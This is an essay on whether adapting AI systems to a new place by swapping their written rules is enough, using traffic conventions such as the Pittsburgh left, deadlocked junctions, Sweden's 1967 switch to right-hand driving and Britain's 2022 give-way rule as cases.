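# Whether AI behavior can be adapted to a new culture or institution by swapping its written rules

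## Written rules, unwritten conventions and the claim to be tested

In rule swapping, engineers or administrators try to adapt an AI system to a new country or institution by replacing its written rules and changing nothing else. For example, they might give a self-driving car built for Germany the French traffic code, or give a chatbot the conduct policy of a new employer. Written rules are easy to change, and anyone can read them afterwards to see what changed. But replacing them may not be enough, because people also follow conventions that they have not written down.

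Human drivers run into the same difficulty. A newcomer to an American city might have memorized the state's traffic code, including the rules for a four-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach. Whoever arrives first goes first, and when two cars arrive side by side, the driver on the left yields. But at five in the afternoon there are four queues and nobody can tell who arrived first, so local drivers settle the order by creeping. They claim the next turn by rolling forward half a meter and give it away by staying put. The newcomer thinks the first creeping driver is about to break the order, so he brakes and waits, and the drivers opposite conclude that he is letting them through. He can lose four turns in a row this way despite knowing every rule.

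The claim under test, that changing a system's written rules will make it fit its new setting, has three versions. In the strong version, new rules are enough, and a system that follows them will behave acceptably from the first day. A single persistent failure that the new rules do not affect would refute this. In the moderate version, new rules close most of the gap between foreign and local behavior, and somebody can fix the rest by other means. Testing this requires measuring how much of the gap closes once the rules change. In the weak version, new rules are necessary, whatever else the system also requires. This would be false if a system came to behave like a local without anyone giving it the local rules, for example by copying local drivers. The weak version does not follow from the strong one, because new rules could be enough without being necessary.

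Engineers do defend the idea. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, an October 2025 survey of ways to put traffic law into automated cars, Manas, Keser and Knoll write that a car driving from one country or state into another "must seamlessly switch its rule set". Their example is the right turn at a red light, which is legal in most US states and illegal in some countries. They also describe designs that aim to let engineers replace the source of the rules without changing the car's decision logic, which is the pure form of rule swapping. But their statement about borders is a requirement, not a trial result, and they are more cautious elsewhere in the survey. They note that social norms and judges' discretion resolve much of what traffic law leaves vague, and that an automated car that never nudges forward at a four-way stop might wait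 there forever. Their position is somewhere between the moderate and weak versions of the claim.

### Rules, conventions and norms

A codified rule is written in an authoritative text, such as a traffic code, a forum's posted rules or a company's policy. Speed limits are an everyday example. Whoever has authority over the text can change the rule on a chosen date by issuing a new version.

Conventions have no such author. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of them in his book *Convention* (1969). One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To restore the connection, one person had to ring back while the other waited, because if both rang, both got a busy signal. Suppose both people care only about restoring the connection. Then it doesn't matter to either of them whether the original caller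 rings back or the other person does. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning that neither person gains by departing from it alone. Oberlin residents settled on the original caller ringing back.

For Lewis, a regular way of acting is a convention when members of a group follow it, expect one another to follow it, and prefer to follow it if the others do, and when some other regularity would have served as well. All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Because an alternative would have served as well, a visitor could not have worked out the Oberlin convention just by reasoning about telephones.

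A social norm is a pattern of behavior that a group expects of its members and backs with approval or disapproval. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a social norm when they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they do not. Queueing, for example, depends on other people's displeasure because jumping the queue gains a person a place. Breaking the Oberlin convention gains the caller nothing but a busy signal. The categories overlap. Driving on the right is a convention in Lewis's sense, but countries that practice it also put it in their traffic codes, and other road users get angry with anyone who forgets.

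Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, use the words a little differently. They define a convention as behavior that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and a norm as behavior encouraged by a society-wide pattern of approval or disapproval. They also draw a useful distinction between explicit and implicit norms. People can state an explicit norm, such as a law or a proverb, as a rule in words that the whole community shares. An implicit norm has no such shared wording, but members of the community agree about particular cases when they see them.

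Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. Within a single community, one person will say a third of a meter, another will name a different distance, and a third will show it with a gesture. The distance also varies by culture. Sussman and Rosenfeld (1982), which they cite, found that Japanese people sat farther apart in conversation than Venezuelans did, with Americans in between. Although researchers can measure the distance, the norm is implicit in the sense that the community has no agreed statement of it to give a newcomer. An average in centimeters does not cover cases such as a crowded bar or a relative who is hard of hearing.

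An explicit and an implicit norm can also conflict. Leibo and colleagues imagine a road where the posted limit is 65 miles per hour but the implicit norm is to drive 75. A driver there has a reason for each speed and may choose differently on different days. They explain the difference between these reasons using a model of the mind based on language models. In this model, an explicit norm is like text that a person holds in mind and continues from, while an implicit norm has already shaped the network that produces the continuation. If that is right, new written rules change the text but not the network, at least at first. Leibo and colleagues think that a law can become a habit after enough repetition.

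They expect explicit rules to be especially powerful where people have no habits yet, as when someone plays an unfamiliar card game. Where an explicit rule conflicts with an implicit norm and there is no chance of disapproval, they expect people to usually follow the implicit norm. These are theoretical predictions, and the card game is only an illustration. The theory suggests that new written rules should work well where an AI system has no trained habits and badly where its trained habits conflict with them.

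### What nobody has written down and what nobody can

Some of what guides behavior is hard to state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* (1967) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Thornton 2013, *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). In his example, a person can recognize a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot tell how. This is tacit knowledge, which people use reliably but cannot fully put into words. Thornton points out that Polanyi's slogan leaves unclear whether people are only unable to tell such knowledge at a given time or could never tell it.

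The success of rule swapping depends heavily on whether a convention is merely unwritten or tacit. An unwritten convention appears in no authoritative text, but someone could describe it. The new rulebook is incomplete without it, and drafters can fix this by asking a local and adding a paragraph. A tacit convention is one that people follow reliably but cannot fully state. Drafters cannot fully capture it however long the document grows, so the system has to learn it another way, from examples, further training or practice among local people. A single habit often contains both. Anyone can describe in a sentence how drivers creep forward at a four-way stop. Local drivers also judge well how far to creep and when another driver's creep means they should give up and wait, but they have trouble explaining how they judge this.

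The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, such as the rules of a language. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins adds that relational knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Either somebody is keeping a secret, or it does not occur to the insider that the outsider needs telling. He holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do so with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee".

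All three feel alike to a person who lacks them. Collins's early fieldwork shows how misleading that can be. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new design of laser already built in the United States. Explicit instructions were available, but Thornton recounts that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone and that everyone who copied the laser had obtained something crucial through personal contact. One hidden factor was the inductance of a component called the top lead. Scientists who copied a working model made the lead short enough without knowing why.

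Once someone understood about the lead, they could add it to the instructions. The lasers are therefore good evidence that instructions that look complete can fail, but not that better instructions must fail too. Collins now classes much of what the laser builders knew as relational. Similarly, a failed rule swap does not by itself show whether the missing convention was tacit or only unwritten. The way to find out is to add the convention to the written rules and see whether the failure goes away.

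### Riding a bicycle in traffic

Collins's example of the hard kind is a cyclist, who uses two skills at once. One is the bodily skill of balancing. Polanyi had given a formula for it: a rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve whose radius r varies as v²/α, where v is the speed. No human can ride by working this out, but a robot with much faster reactions might, so Collins concluded that balance is not quite as tacit as it had seemed. Thornton objects that this confuses the task with the knowledge, since what a robot can do has no bearing on how a human cyclist knows how to ride. The objection seems fair as philosophy, but it matters less to someone adapting a machine, who mainly wants to know whether the task can be described in a way that a machine can use.

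Riding in traffic is different, and Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes Collins's explanation of why. A cyclist can ride safely only by understanding the unspoken conventions of traffic, which vary hugely between places, periods and cultures, and which nobody can describe in moment-to-moment detail. Collins ties these conventions to membership of a society by comparing them with language. The whole body of speakers decides what counts as current English and keeps changing it, while an individual speaker only borrows it. If traffic works the same way, a move is correct when local road users currently accept it, and a cyclist learns what they accept, and keeps up with changes, by riding among them. A description that was accurate last year may already be slightly wrong.

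Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* applies the same point to medicine. A doctor can follow a written procedure for diagnosing a rash only after telling the rash from a bruise or a burn. The patient must also have found it troublesome enough to seek help, and that threshold differs between cultures. Patients whom Henry interviewed could put some judgments of this kind into words. One was satisfied with a doctor for being much kinder than the previous one. Henry doubts that anyone could turn such remarks into a general formula for what satisfies patients. So people can report a judgment that draws on collective knowledge, and sometimes give a reason for it, without being able to state the rule.

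In the passage that Kiesling quotes, Collins went further and called the conventions of traffic "unknowable to any entity but humans". That claim has held up less well than the rest, and Collins has since changed his position. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, contrasts two kinds of AI. In the older kind, programmers wrote down rules drawn from their own understanding or from interviews with experts, and the programs had trouble with things like legitimate rule-breaking, which Collins regards as a normal part of following rules. Neural networks learn from large amounts of human language, which he considers much closer to the way people grow into a society. He also argues that thorough immersion in a group's talk can substitute for much of its practice.

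He still sees a gap because the networks had no early upbringing in a family, which he considers the foundation of moral understanding. A follow-up paper, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts language models' failures into thirteen kinds and relates them to one main cause, the sources of the models' information. None of this supports the strong version of the claim, but it leaves open that a machine could acquire tacit conventions if it learns from the people who follow them and not only from their written rules.

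### Why no rule covers all of its own applications

A more general argument, which applies to written rules of every kind, comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Thornton sets out the version given by Collins, who writes, "Rules can never contain all the rules for their own application." If someone is asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way, the obvious answer is 10, 12, 14, 16, but in a cheering crowd the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?" The instruction does not settle the answer, because there are many ways of being the same. If the teacher instead says to add a 2 each time, a perverse pupil could write a 2 after the 8 to get 82, then 822, then 8222, and protest that each step added a 2. The teacher can issue a further rule about what adding means, but a pupil can misread that one as well, and the explanations never reach a rule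 that needs no explaining.

Wittgenstein replied that a doubt may be possible in certain circumstances without anyone actually having it, so people are not always guessing. Thornton mentions the stop sign, which leaves regular drivers in no doubt. They have had the same training and live among others who follow the same practice, which usually settles what a rule requires before the question arises.

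The reply works for readers who share the training. Swapping the rules gives a text to a system trained elsewhere, which may find it unclear in ways that local readers never did. For example, an instruction to keep a safe distance is clear enough to drivers who learned on the same roads, but much less clear to a system that learned on different ones. The regress applies equally to every rule, including the many that transfer without trouble, so it can't show how much misreading will remain after a particular swap. That has to be determined case by case.

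### Questions for each case

Judging each case requires knowing what people swapped, what they measured and what remained wrong. Often they changed more than the text. If a developer supplies new rules together with worked local examples, a good result is weak evidence about the rules alone. The conclusion can also depend on the measure, because a system can obey the local rules without behaving acceptably to local people, as the newcomer did at the four-way stop. Where something remained wrong, it is most useful to know whether anyone went on to write down the missing convention, and whether the system then got it right.

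## The Pittsburgh left and other yielding customs

The Pittsburgh left is a custom at traffic lights in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. When the light turns green for both directions and there is no green arrow for left turns, the first driver going straight waits briefly to let an oncoming driver turn left. Raj Rajkumar, an engineer at the city's Carnegie Mellon University, explained the custom in NPR's *Uber To Roll Out Self-Driving Cars In Pittsburgh* (2016) and stressed that it covers only the first car turning left.

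The Pittsburgh left reverses a clear written order, whereas creeping at a four-way stop fills a gap where the order has become unclear. Section 3322 of Pennsylvania's vehicle code, *Vehicle turning left*, requires a driver turning left to yield to any oncoming vehicle "so close as to constitute a hazard". This duty falls only on the turning driver, so an oncoming driver who waits at a green light doesn't violate the section, but a driver who turns in front of a car that is about to move does. The violation is arguably less clear when the oncoming driver has waved the turning driver through, since a car that stands still by choice is hardly a hazard, but the journalists who cover the custom call all of it illegal.

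Those journalists also supplied almost everything on record about the custom. Pittsburgh Magazine's *When Can You Make a Pittsburgh Left?* describes a polite form, in which the oncoming driver waves or flashes the headlights, and a rude one, in which the turning driver darts across uninvited. It calls the origins murky but repeats a guess that drivers came up with the custom to prevent bottlenecks because the city's original streets had no left-turn lanes.

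Bill Peduto, a former mayor, defended the custom as an example of Pittsburghers' kindness. Le'Veon Bell, then a running back for the city's football team, condemned it in 2016 after a driver cut him off and waved thanks out of the window, although Bell had given no signal. In *The right and wrong of the Pittsburgh Left*, Deppen (2022) admits to making, offering and dodging such turns. Deppen reports that supporters say the custom eases gridlock, while critics say the hurrying turner forgets about people crossing the street, and thinks both can be true. None of these accounts includes data on how often drivers make the turn, or on delays or crashes.

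### Self-driving cars in Pittsburgh

Uber began testing self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, with employees in the front seats. Rajkumar said at the time that the cars would have to take the custom into account. Uber decided its cars would not practice it. "We're following the rules on this one," Emily Duff Bartel of Uber said in NPR's *Pittsburgh Offers Driving Lessons For Uber's Autonomous Cars* (2017). On a short ride for that story, the car stopped for a full three seconds at stop signs and never exceeded the speed limit, but the employees had to steer it around a parked truck. NPR also cited a report that humans took over about every 0.8 miles, so the custom was not the cars' only difficulty.

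Bartel's answer covers only the turns that Uber's own cars make. A car that never makes a Pittsburgh left will still encounter other drivers making them when it is first in line and going straight, and no company can prevent that. Deppen says the custom greatly confused the driverless cars of 2016 and that programmers eventually had to account for it. That is plausible, but Deppen doesn't describe any incident or fix.

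Bryan Salesky, the head of Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, took a similar view in 2021. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Every city's drivers have quirks* that a robot car must be aware of such local habits to fit in with other traffic, and that cars that drive unnaturally will make people mad. This was his opinion, not a test result.

Waymo, Google's sister company, is now driving autonomously in Pittsburgh with a safety driver behind the wheel. In September 2026 it did not yet have state permission to remove the safety driver, according to WPXI's *Waymo's autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026). Axios (2026) told future passengers not to expect speeding, because the vehicle "does not mimic other drivers' behaviors". A car that does not copy a local habit may still need to predict when other drivers will follow it. Whether the car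 should ever follow an unlawful custom itself is a separate question.

### A game with two drivers

A small game shows why even a law-abiding driver needs to know about the custom. Two drivers face each other as the light turns green, one turning left and the other going straight. Each must go or wait without seeing what the other chooses. We can score the outcomes with invented numbers. If both go, they crash and lose 100 points each. If both wait, they lose 2 points each for the time spent sorting it out. If only one goes, that driver loses nothing and the one who waits loses 1 point. In the table, the first number in each cell is the loss to the driver going straight and the second is the loss to the turner.

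| | Turner goes | Turner waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight driver goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 1 |
| **Straight driver waits** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the legal order, the straight driver goes and the turner waits. This is an equilibrium because neither driver gains by switching alone. Going would raise the turner's loss from 1 to 100, and waiting would raise the straight driver's loss from 0 to 2.

The customary order, in which the turner goes and the straight driver waits, is also an equilibrium, because neither driver would gain by switching alone. If the straight driver also went, that driver's loss would rise from 1 to 100. If the turner also waited, the turner's loss would rise from 0 to 2. The two drivers' losses add up to 1 in both orders, so nothing in the game favors the law over the custom. The situation resembles Lewis's telephone callers, except that each driver would prefer to be the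 one who goes.

Now suppose that the straight driver doesn't know which order the turner will follow, and puts the chance that the turner goes at p. Going costs 100 if the turner goes and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 100p. Waiting costs 1 if the turner goes and 2 if not, which comes to p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p. The straight driver should therefore go only if

100p < 2 − p,

which means that p must be below 2/101, or just under 2%.

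Suppose two cities have the same traffic code. In the first, one in 200 left-turning drivers goes ahead of oncoming traffic. A driver heading straight has an expected loss of 0.5 from going and almost 2 from waiting, so the driver should go. In the second, one in ten goes ahead, which makes the expected loss 10 from going and 1.9 from waiting, so the driver should wait. The best choice depends on p, the share of local drivers who turn first, which isn't written in any statute. Philadelphia and Pittsburgh are both in Pennsylvania and share section 3322. If the custom is peculiar to Pittsburgh, as NPR reported, an engineer moving a car between the two cities has no written yielding rule to swap.

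The custom also matters even when it is rare. Under these assumptions, straight drivers are better off waiting if as few as three turners in a hundred go first. Once straight drivers start waiting, more turners can safely go, which gives straight drivers more reason to wait. The turner faces the same calculation and should go only if the chance that the oncoming driver goes is below 2%. The wave and the flash of headlights may be useful because a turner needs to be almost certain that the other driver will wait.

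Taken literally, the game makes drivers far too timid. A crash is surely more than a hundred times as bad as a short wait. If it were 10,000 times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 0.02%, or one turner in 5,000, and hardly anybody would drive off at a green light. Real drivers do, because they can roll ahead slowly, watch the turner's front wheels and stop if the wheels start to move. In the game, each driver chooses once, without seeing what the other does, and can't signal, creep forward or brake.

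*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) applies this idea to self-driving cars. It notes that left-turners violate the yielding rule often enough that a self-driving car must be prepared to yield to them. The proposed planner prepares to proceed if the other car brakes and to yield if it doesn't. In a simulated crossing, the planner had both responses ready before it could tell whether the other car would brake.

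This weakens the argument from p, because a car that can still stop does not need to guess as well. But local knowledge still matters, because drivers in Pittsburgh offer an oncoming car the left turn by holding back at a green light. A turning driver may mistake a self-driving car's caution for that offer, and the car's slow start would then increase the chance of the turn it was meant to guard against.

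The game also leaves out drivers waiting behind and pedestrians, who can get hurt despite having no move to make. It leaves out the police too. If a turner who went first faced an expected fine of more than 2, the turner would be better off waiting even if the oncoming driver also waited, and the customary equilibrium would disappear. The law can therefore affect the custom, but only by changing what drivers expect to happen to them.

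### Yielding under a single rule in Sweden

In the game, p can vary while the written rule stays the same. Björklund and Åberg (2005) found something similar in a survey of 1,276 Swedish drivers aged 18 to 74. They asked the drivers how often they would yield to another car at each of ten imaginary crossings. None of the crossings had a major road, so the same formal rule, to yield to traffic from the right, applied at all ten.

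Drivers' answers depended on the width of the road and the other driver's behavior as well as on which side the other car came from, so they were not simply following the right-hand rule. *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations* (Strelau and Deml, 2026) reports that some drivers treated the road that ran straight through as a main road and did not yield to cars coming from the side. One group of drivers reported rarely yielding, and another reported always yielding. A third mostly obeyed the right-hand rule, and a fourth gave answers that changed from one crossing to the next.

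These are drivers' reports about imaginary crossings, so they can't supply a value of p for a real one. But Björklund and Åberg kept the rule fixed, so the law is unlikely to explain the differences. Their results fit the moderate version of the claim better than the strong one, because the formal rule explained an important part of the yielding but left much of it unexplained. Some of the rest seems easy to write down. Once someone has noticed that a road's width matters, an engineer can measure it and include it in a model of other drivers. It is harder to tell from an approaching car which of the four groups its driver belongs to.

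### Junctions where nobody has priority

Sometimes the written rules don't determine who goes first. In Germany, drivers at a junction without priority signs yield to traffic from the right, and drivers turning left yield to oncoming traffic. Suppose three cars reach a T-junction together. The car from the left is going straight, while the car from the right and the car from the side street both want to turn left. The car from the left must yield to the car from the side street, which is on its right. The car from the side street must yield to the car from the right for the same reason. The car from the right must yield to the car from the left because it would turn across that car's path, so none of the three may go first.

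The same rules produce this deadlock in Austria and the Netherlands. It also occurs in real traffic. Strelau and Deml, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, cite a five-hour observation of one intersection in which 9% of the interactions between vehicles were deadlocks.

In Strelau and Deml's online experiment, 140 drivers watched videos of simulated approaches to a T-junction, seen from the driver's seat. Each video stopped one second before all three cars came to a halt. On average, the drivers put their chance of going first at 21%. One group of 33 was also asked who had priority. They gave the correct answer, nobody, only 6% of the time, and chose another car approaching from the right 43% of the time. Having more time helped a little. When all the participants could study a diagram for as long as they liked, 16% answered correctly.

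Strelau and Deml's results suggest that most drivers in a deadlock think the law gives one car priority, but disagree about which one. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that drivers recognized the deadlock and then negotiated. Drivers who believed they had priority said they were likely to go first. Those who correctly saw that nobody had priority were about as hesitant as those who thought another car had it. A self-driving car that applied the German traffic code perfectly would therefore predict other drivers' behavior badly if it was designed to assume that they applied the code the same way.

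Strelau and Deml recommend that a self-driving car approaching from the right go first, because human drivers most often expect that car to go. It should slow down but keep rolling to show the other drivers what it intends. They warn that flashing the headlights is unreliable, since the wrong driver may respond. In Pittsburgh, a flash is a familiar way to offer someone the left turn, but usually only two drivers there need to understand it.

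The participants were mostly young, with average ages of 25 to 28 across the groups, and risked nothing by answering wrongly. Strelau and Deml also didn't test their advice on passengers in a self-driving car. Still, the advice is short, and an engineer could add it to a car's instructions. It could not have come from the traffic code, because it depends on what drivers wrongly believe about the code. A legislature could break the deadlock with another priority rule, but drivers who already overlook one of the two existing rules might overlook the new one too.

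Researchers at Carnegie Mellon tried another approach for streets where parked cars leave room for only one vehicle to pass. Christoph Killing, a lead researcher, told Felton (2021) in *Carnegie Mellon researchers teach autonomous vehicles to navigate narrow, car-lined streets* that two cars designed only for safety will both pull over, and neither will get through. The team modeled drivers with different degrees of cooperation and aggression and trained a system to deal with them. Killing reported success in over 99% of cases, even though the system had no advance information about what kind of driver it was facing. He named the Pittsburgh left as a similar problem. Unlike passing on a narrow street, the Pittsburgh left is covered by a written rule, which the custom contradicts.

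### Writing the custom down

Engineers could try to account for the Pittsburgh left, an unwritten custom, by adding it to the rule set, but the new rule would have to be specific to the city rather than the country. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of region-specific driving knowledge, has separate entries for turning across oncoming traffic in countries including the United States, Britain and China. Its American entry for a left turn on a plain green light lists a single expected action, which is to yield to oncoming traffic and pedestrians and turn only when there is a safe gap.

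A first draft of the Pittsburgh rule might say that when a light without a left-turn arrow turns green, the first oncoming car waits while a left-turning car crosses. This doesn't specify how many cars may turn. Rajkumar's answer was one, which a drafter can add in a few words, but the waiting car still has to cope with a second driver who follows the first one through.

The draft also doesn't cover junctions with two oncoming lanes. Tim Rogers, who owns a driving school near the city, warned in Pittsburgh Magazine about turning when only one of two oncoming drivers is waving. That driver can't promise that the driver in the next lane will wait. The rule could require the front driver in every oncoming lane to wait, but the turning driver would then have to judge whether the second driver was waiting or just slow to start.

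People crossing the side street are missing too. According to Deppen, Pittsburgh has been designing intersections to discourage the custom, partly with lights that give walkers and cyclists a longer head start. Those walkers and cyclists may already be in the turner's path when the cars get their green light. A drafter could forbid the turn whenever somebody is crossing or about to cross, but would have trouble defining "about to".

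It is even harder to write a rule for when the oncoming driver does not wave. Bell thought the lack of a signal meant no, but the driver who cut him off evidently did not. An oncoming driver who stays put for a second after the light turns green may be offering the turn or looking at a phone. The driver turning left may also not want the offer, and Deppen quotes a newcomer who tried to decline it and found that the oncoming drivers got angry. The custom is therefore partly a social norm, and a complete rule would have to include when it is acceptable to refuse.

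The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 455/07* defines the maneuver in order to ban it as a stunt. The definition covers a driver who has stopped at a red light, facing at least one vehicle that has also stopped for the red. The driver then turns immediately before or after both sides get a plain green, in a way that indicates an intention to get across before the facing vehicle can go straight. This definition is good evidence that the outline of the custom can be written down.

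But a ban is easier to apply than an instruction. A police officer can apply it after seeing the turn, and under this wording it doesn't matter whether the oncoming driver waved. A car approaching the junction has perhaps a second to predict what the other driver will do.

Much of the reply therefore succeeds. A patient drafter could cover the number of cars, the extra lane and most of the trouble with pedestrians. Interpreting a driver who hesitates without waving probably takes examples or practice. Even a perfect description of the custom would leave out p, which is how many drivers follow it at a given junction. Someone could write that down too, but only after counting turns there, and they would have to count again after the city changed the lights.

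## What happened when written traffic rules changed: Sweden in 1967 and Britain in 2022

When a government changes a traffic rule for a whole country on a single date, researchers can see how far behavior follows the written rule. In September 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, and drivers changed over that morning. In January 2022 Britain told drivers to give way to pedestrians waiting to cross a side road. When researchers later watched junctions in London, fewer than a third of drivers gave way.

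### Sweden changes sides

In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left, according to Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* (1968). But Sweden's neighbors drove on the right, and cross-border traffic was growing fast. In May 1963 Parliament voted almost 6 to 1 to switch, which left more than four years to prepare.

Baldwin, an official at the US Department of Transportation, put the cost of the switch at about 600 million kronor, then $120 million. More than half went on converting buses, streetcars and other vehicles, about 40% on streets, signs and signals, and only about 5% on information and training. Workers replaced or added about 220,000 signs and kept many of them covered until the day of the switch. They painted the new road markings in white next to the old yellow ones, and the authorities told drivers to follow the yellow markings until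 the switch and the white ones afterwards. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so they needed little more than new headlamps.

The planners worried most about drivers' reflexes. They tested in simulation whether drivers should practice before the switch, and found that people who drove on the left, then on the right, then on the left again made more mistakes than people who stayed on the left throughout. They therefore advised against practice, and Swedish drivers received only instructions before the switch.

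Sweden widely publicized its switch to driving on the right. The campaign used newspapers, radio, television, posters and flyers, according to *Motormännens Riksförbund (M) celebrates 50 years of driving on the right*, an article from the FIA, the international motoring federation. The podcast 99% Invisible describes a pamphlet that introduced a new road sign with an H for *höger*, the Swedish word for right, and stressed the date, 3 September 1967. Drivers could put an H sticker inside the windshield as a reminder. The mass media could reach about 90% of the population, according to *Dagen då vi bytte sida* (2019), a retrospective by the Swedish traffic consultancy Trivector. Campaign workers visited isolated, elderly, sick and disabled people at home, and produced material for people who were deaf, had poor sight or did not speak Swedish.

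On the night of the switch, Trivector says, only essential vehicles such as ambulances, buses and taxis could drive between 1 and 6 a.m. At 4:50 all vehicles on the road had to stop on the left. Traffic switched to the right at 5:00, and Baldwin reports applause and a few cheers as vehicles moved over. By the afternoon, Stockholm was full of "Sunday drivers" who wanted to try out the new side.

Official figures in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015) show that road deaths fell after the switch, but the fall did not last. Trivector describes the fall as dramatic.

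| Year | People killed | Pedestrians killed | Accidents with death or injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1,313 | 297 | 16,210 |
| 1967 | 1,077 | 195 | 15,408 |
| 1968 | 1,262 | 260 | 16,817 |
| 1969 | 1,275 | 255 | 17,337 |
| 1970 | 1,307 | 308 | 16,636 |

Road deaths in 1967 were 18% lower than the year before, but by 1970 they were almost back to the old level. The 1967 figure also combines eight months of driving on the left with four on the right. In the first two months after the switch, according to Baldwin, fatal accidents were far below the usual number for the season and accidents as a whole were about average, although more cyclists and moped riders than usual were hurt in the first few weeks.

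The new side of the road probably does not explain the dip. The authorities had lowered speed limits for the switch, from 50 to 40 kilometers per hour in towns, and began raising them by the end of October. People may also have been more careful for a while. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless), a debate with arguments on both sides, includes the view that drivers in countries that changed sides took extra care until they found the danger smaller than they had feared. For the question of written rules, it matters more that the feared wave of collisions never came.

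The new rule did not replace every habit. A survey for the official commission found that the average driver had slipped back into left-hand driving at least once. Pedestrians had more trouble. Before the switch, 70% of them looked right before stepping off the curb and only 15% looked left, where the nearest cars would now come from. Nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings in the first days to remind them. In late October, about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way first as had under the old system. They knew which way to look and had every reason to do it, so their mistakes came from habit.

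### Britain tells drivers to give way

Rule H2 of Britain's Highway Code took effect on 29 January 2022. Under it, drivers turning at a junction should give way to pedestrians "crossing or waiting to cross" the road they are turning into or out of. The Code already protected people who had started to cross, so the rule extended that protection to people still waiting. In its summary of the changes to *The Highway Code*, the government says its 2020 review received more than 20,000 responses and that most respondents favored all the changes.

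In *Driver compliance with the 2022 UK highway code rule on giving way*, O'Toole, Christie and Poulter (2025) report on 809 encounters in London between a driver turning into a side road and a pedestrian approaching or waiting at it. Only 31% of drivers complied with the rule. Women and taxi drivers yielded more often than other drivers, and drivers yielded more often to groups than to lone pedestrians. There was no comparable count from before 2022, so the study does not show whether the rule raised compliance.

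In *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions* (2026), the same three researchers, Poulter, O'Toole and Christie, then asked 584 British drivers what they would do. The sample was recruited online and matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each driver saw 32 photographs of a turn into a side road, each for a second and a half. The researchers had edited the photographs so that, for example, the same pedestrian was either waiting or stepping out. After each photograph, drivers rated how likely they were to give way, from 1 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely), and who had the right of way, from 1 (definitely the driver) to 6 (definitely the pedestrian).

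For a left turn with no marked crossing, drivers' answers averaged 5.18 for yielding to a pedestrian who was stepping out but 3.87 for one who was waiting. They also leaned toward thinking they had priority over the waiting pedestrian, with an average of 3.18. Their answers were closer to the old rule than to the new one, though most people would brake for somebody in front of the car regardless of the Code.

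Only 45% of the drivers picked the correct version of Rule H2 from four options. Knowing the rule was the best predictor of willingness to yield, ahead of age, past crashes and attitudes to traffic law. But it was associated with a right-of-way rating about 1.3 points higher and a yielding rating only 0.7 points higher. Some drivers apparently knew that the pedestrian had priority and still did not expect to stop. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the correlations may arise because considerate drivers are more likely to learn such rules. The drivers were also rating still photographs, with nobody behind them waiting to turn, so they may have overstated their willingness to yield.

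### Why the Swedish rule enforced itself

Everyone kept to the new side because it was safer to drive on the side most others used. If a share q of oncoming drivers keeps to the right, a driver on the right is in danger from the remaining 1 − q, and a driver on the left is in danger from q. The right is therefore safer whenever q is more than one half. On Saturday q was close to 0, so anyone who tried the new rule early risked a head-on collision. By Sunday morning q was close to 1, and anyone who kept to the old rule faced the same danger.

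The written rule alone could not have made the switch work, because people also had to expect everyone else to change at the same moment. Much of the preparation served to create that expectation. From the pamphlets, the stickers and the ban on night driving, drivers learned what to do and saw that everyone else had heard the same thing. A gradual change in which volunteers switched first would have killed people.

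*Effekter av vidtagna trafiksäkerhetsåtgärder under perioden 1968-1976* (1978), a report from Sweden's road research institute, found that some groups of road users knew the traffic rules less well by then than just after the switch. But drivers didn't need to remember a pamphlet to stay on the right, because anyone who forgot would see traffic coming toward them in their lane.

A British driver who ignores Rule H2 gets no such reminder. The car turns without stopping, and the pedestrian waits a few seconds longer. The driver saves time whether or not other drivers follow the rule, as long as the pedestrian is still waiting on the curb. The pedestrian could claim priority by stepping out, but a misjudgment would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver. As in the game between two drivers at a green light, the old pattern is an equilibrium because neither the driver nor the pedestrian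 gains by changing alone.

Yielding to pedestrians might also last in Britain if it ever became the norm. If nearly all drivers yielded, pedestrians would walk out with little hesitation, and the rest would have to stop for them. But the rule gives no driver a reason to start yielding before others do, and a pedestrian at the curb can't tell which drivers now yield.

Sweden offers a closer comparison, because it changed a yielding rule on the same morning. Baldwin writes that drivers had previously yielded to vehicles from the left and now had to yield to vehicles from the right. The authorities announced that they would apply the new rule much more strictly than the old one. Yet in Björklund and Åberg's survey, published 38 years later, Swedish drivers still differed widely in whether they would yield to a car from the right. Both rules changed in the same country, on the same date and with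 the same publicity campaign, but a driver can gain a few seconds by not yielding and gains nothing by driving on the wrong side.

### Ignorance, weak enforcement and too little time

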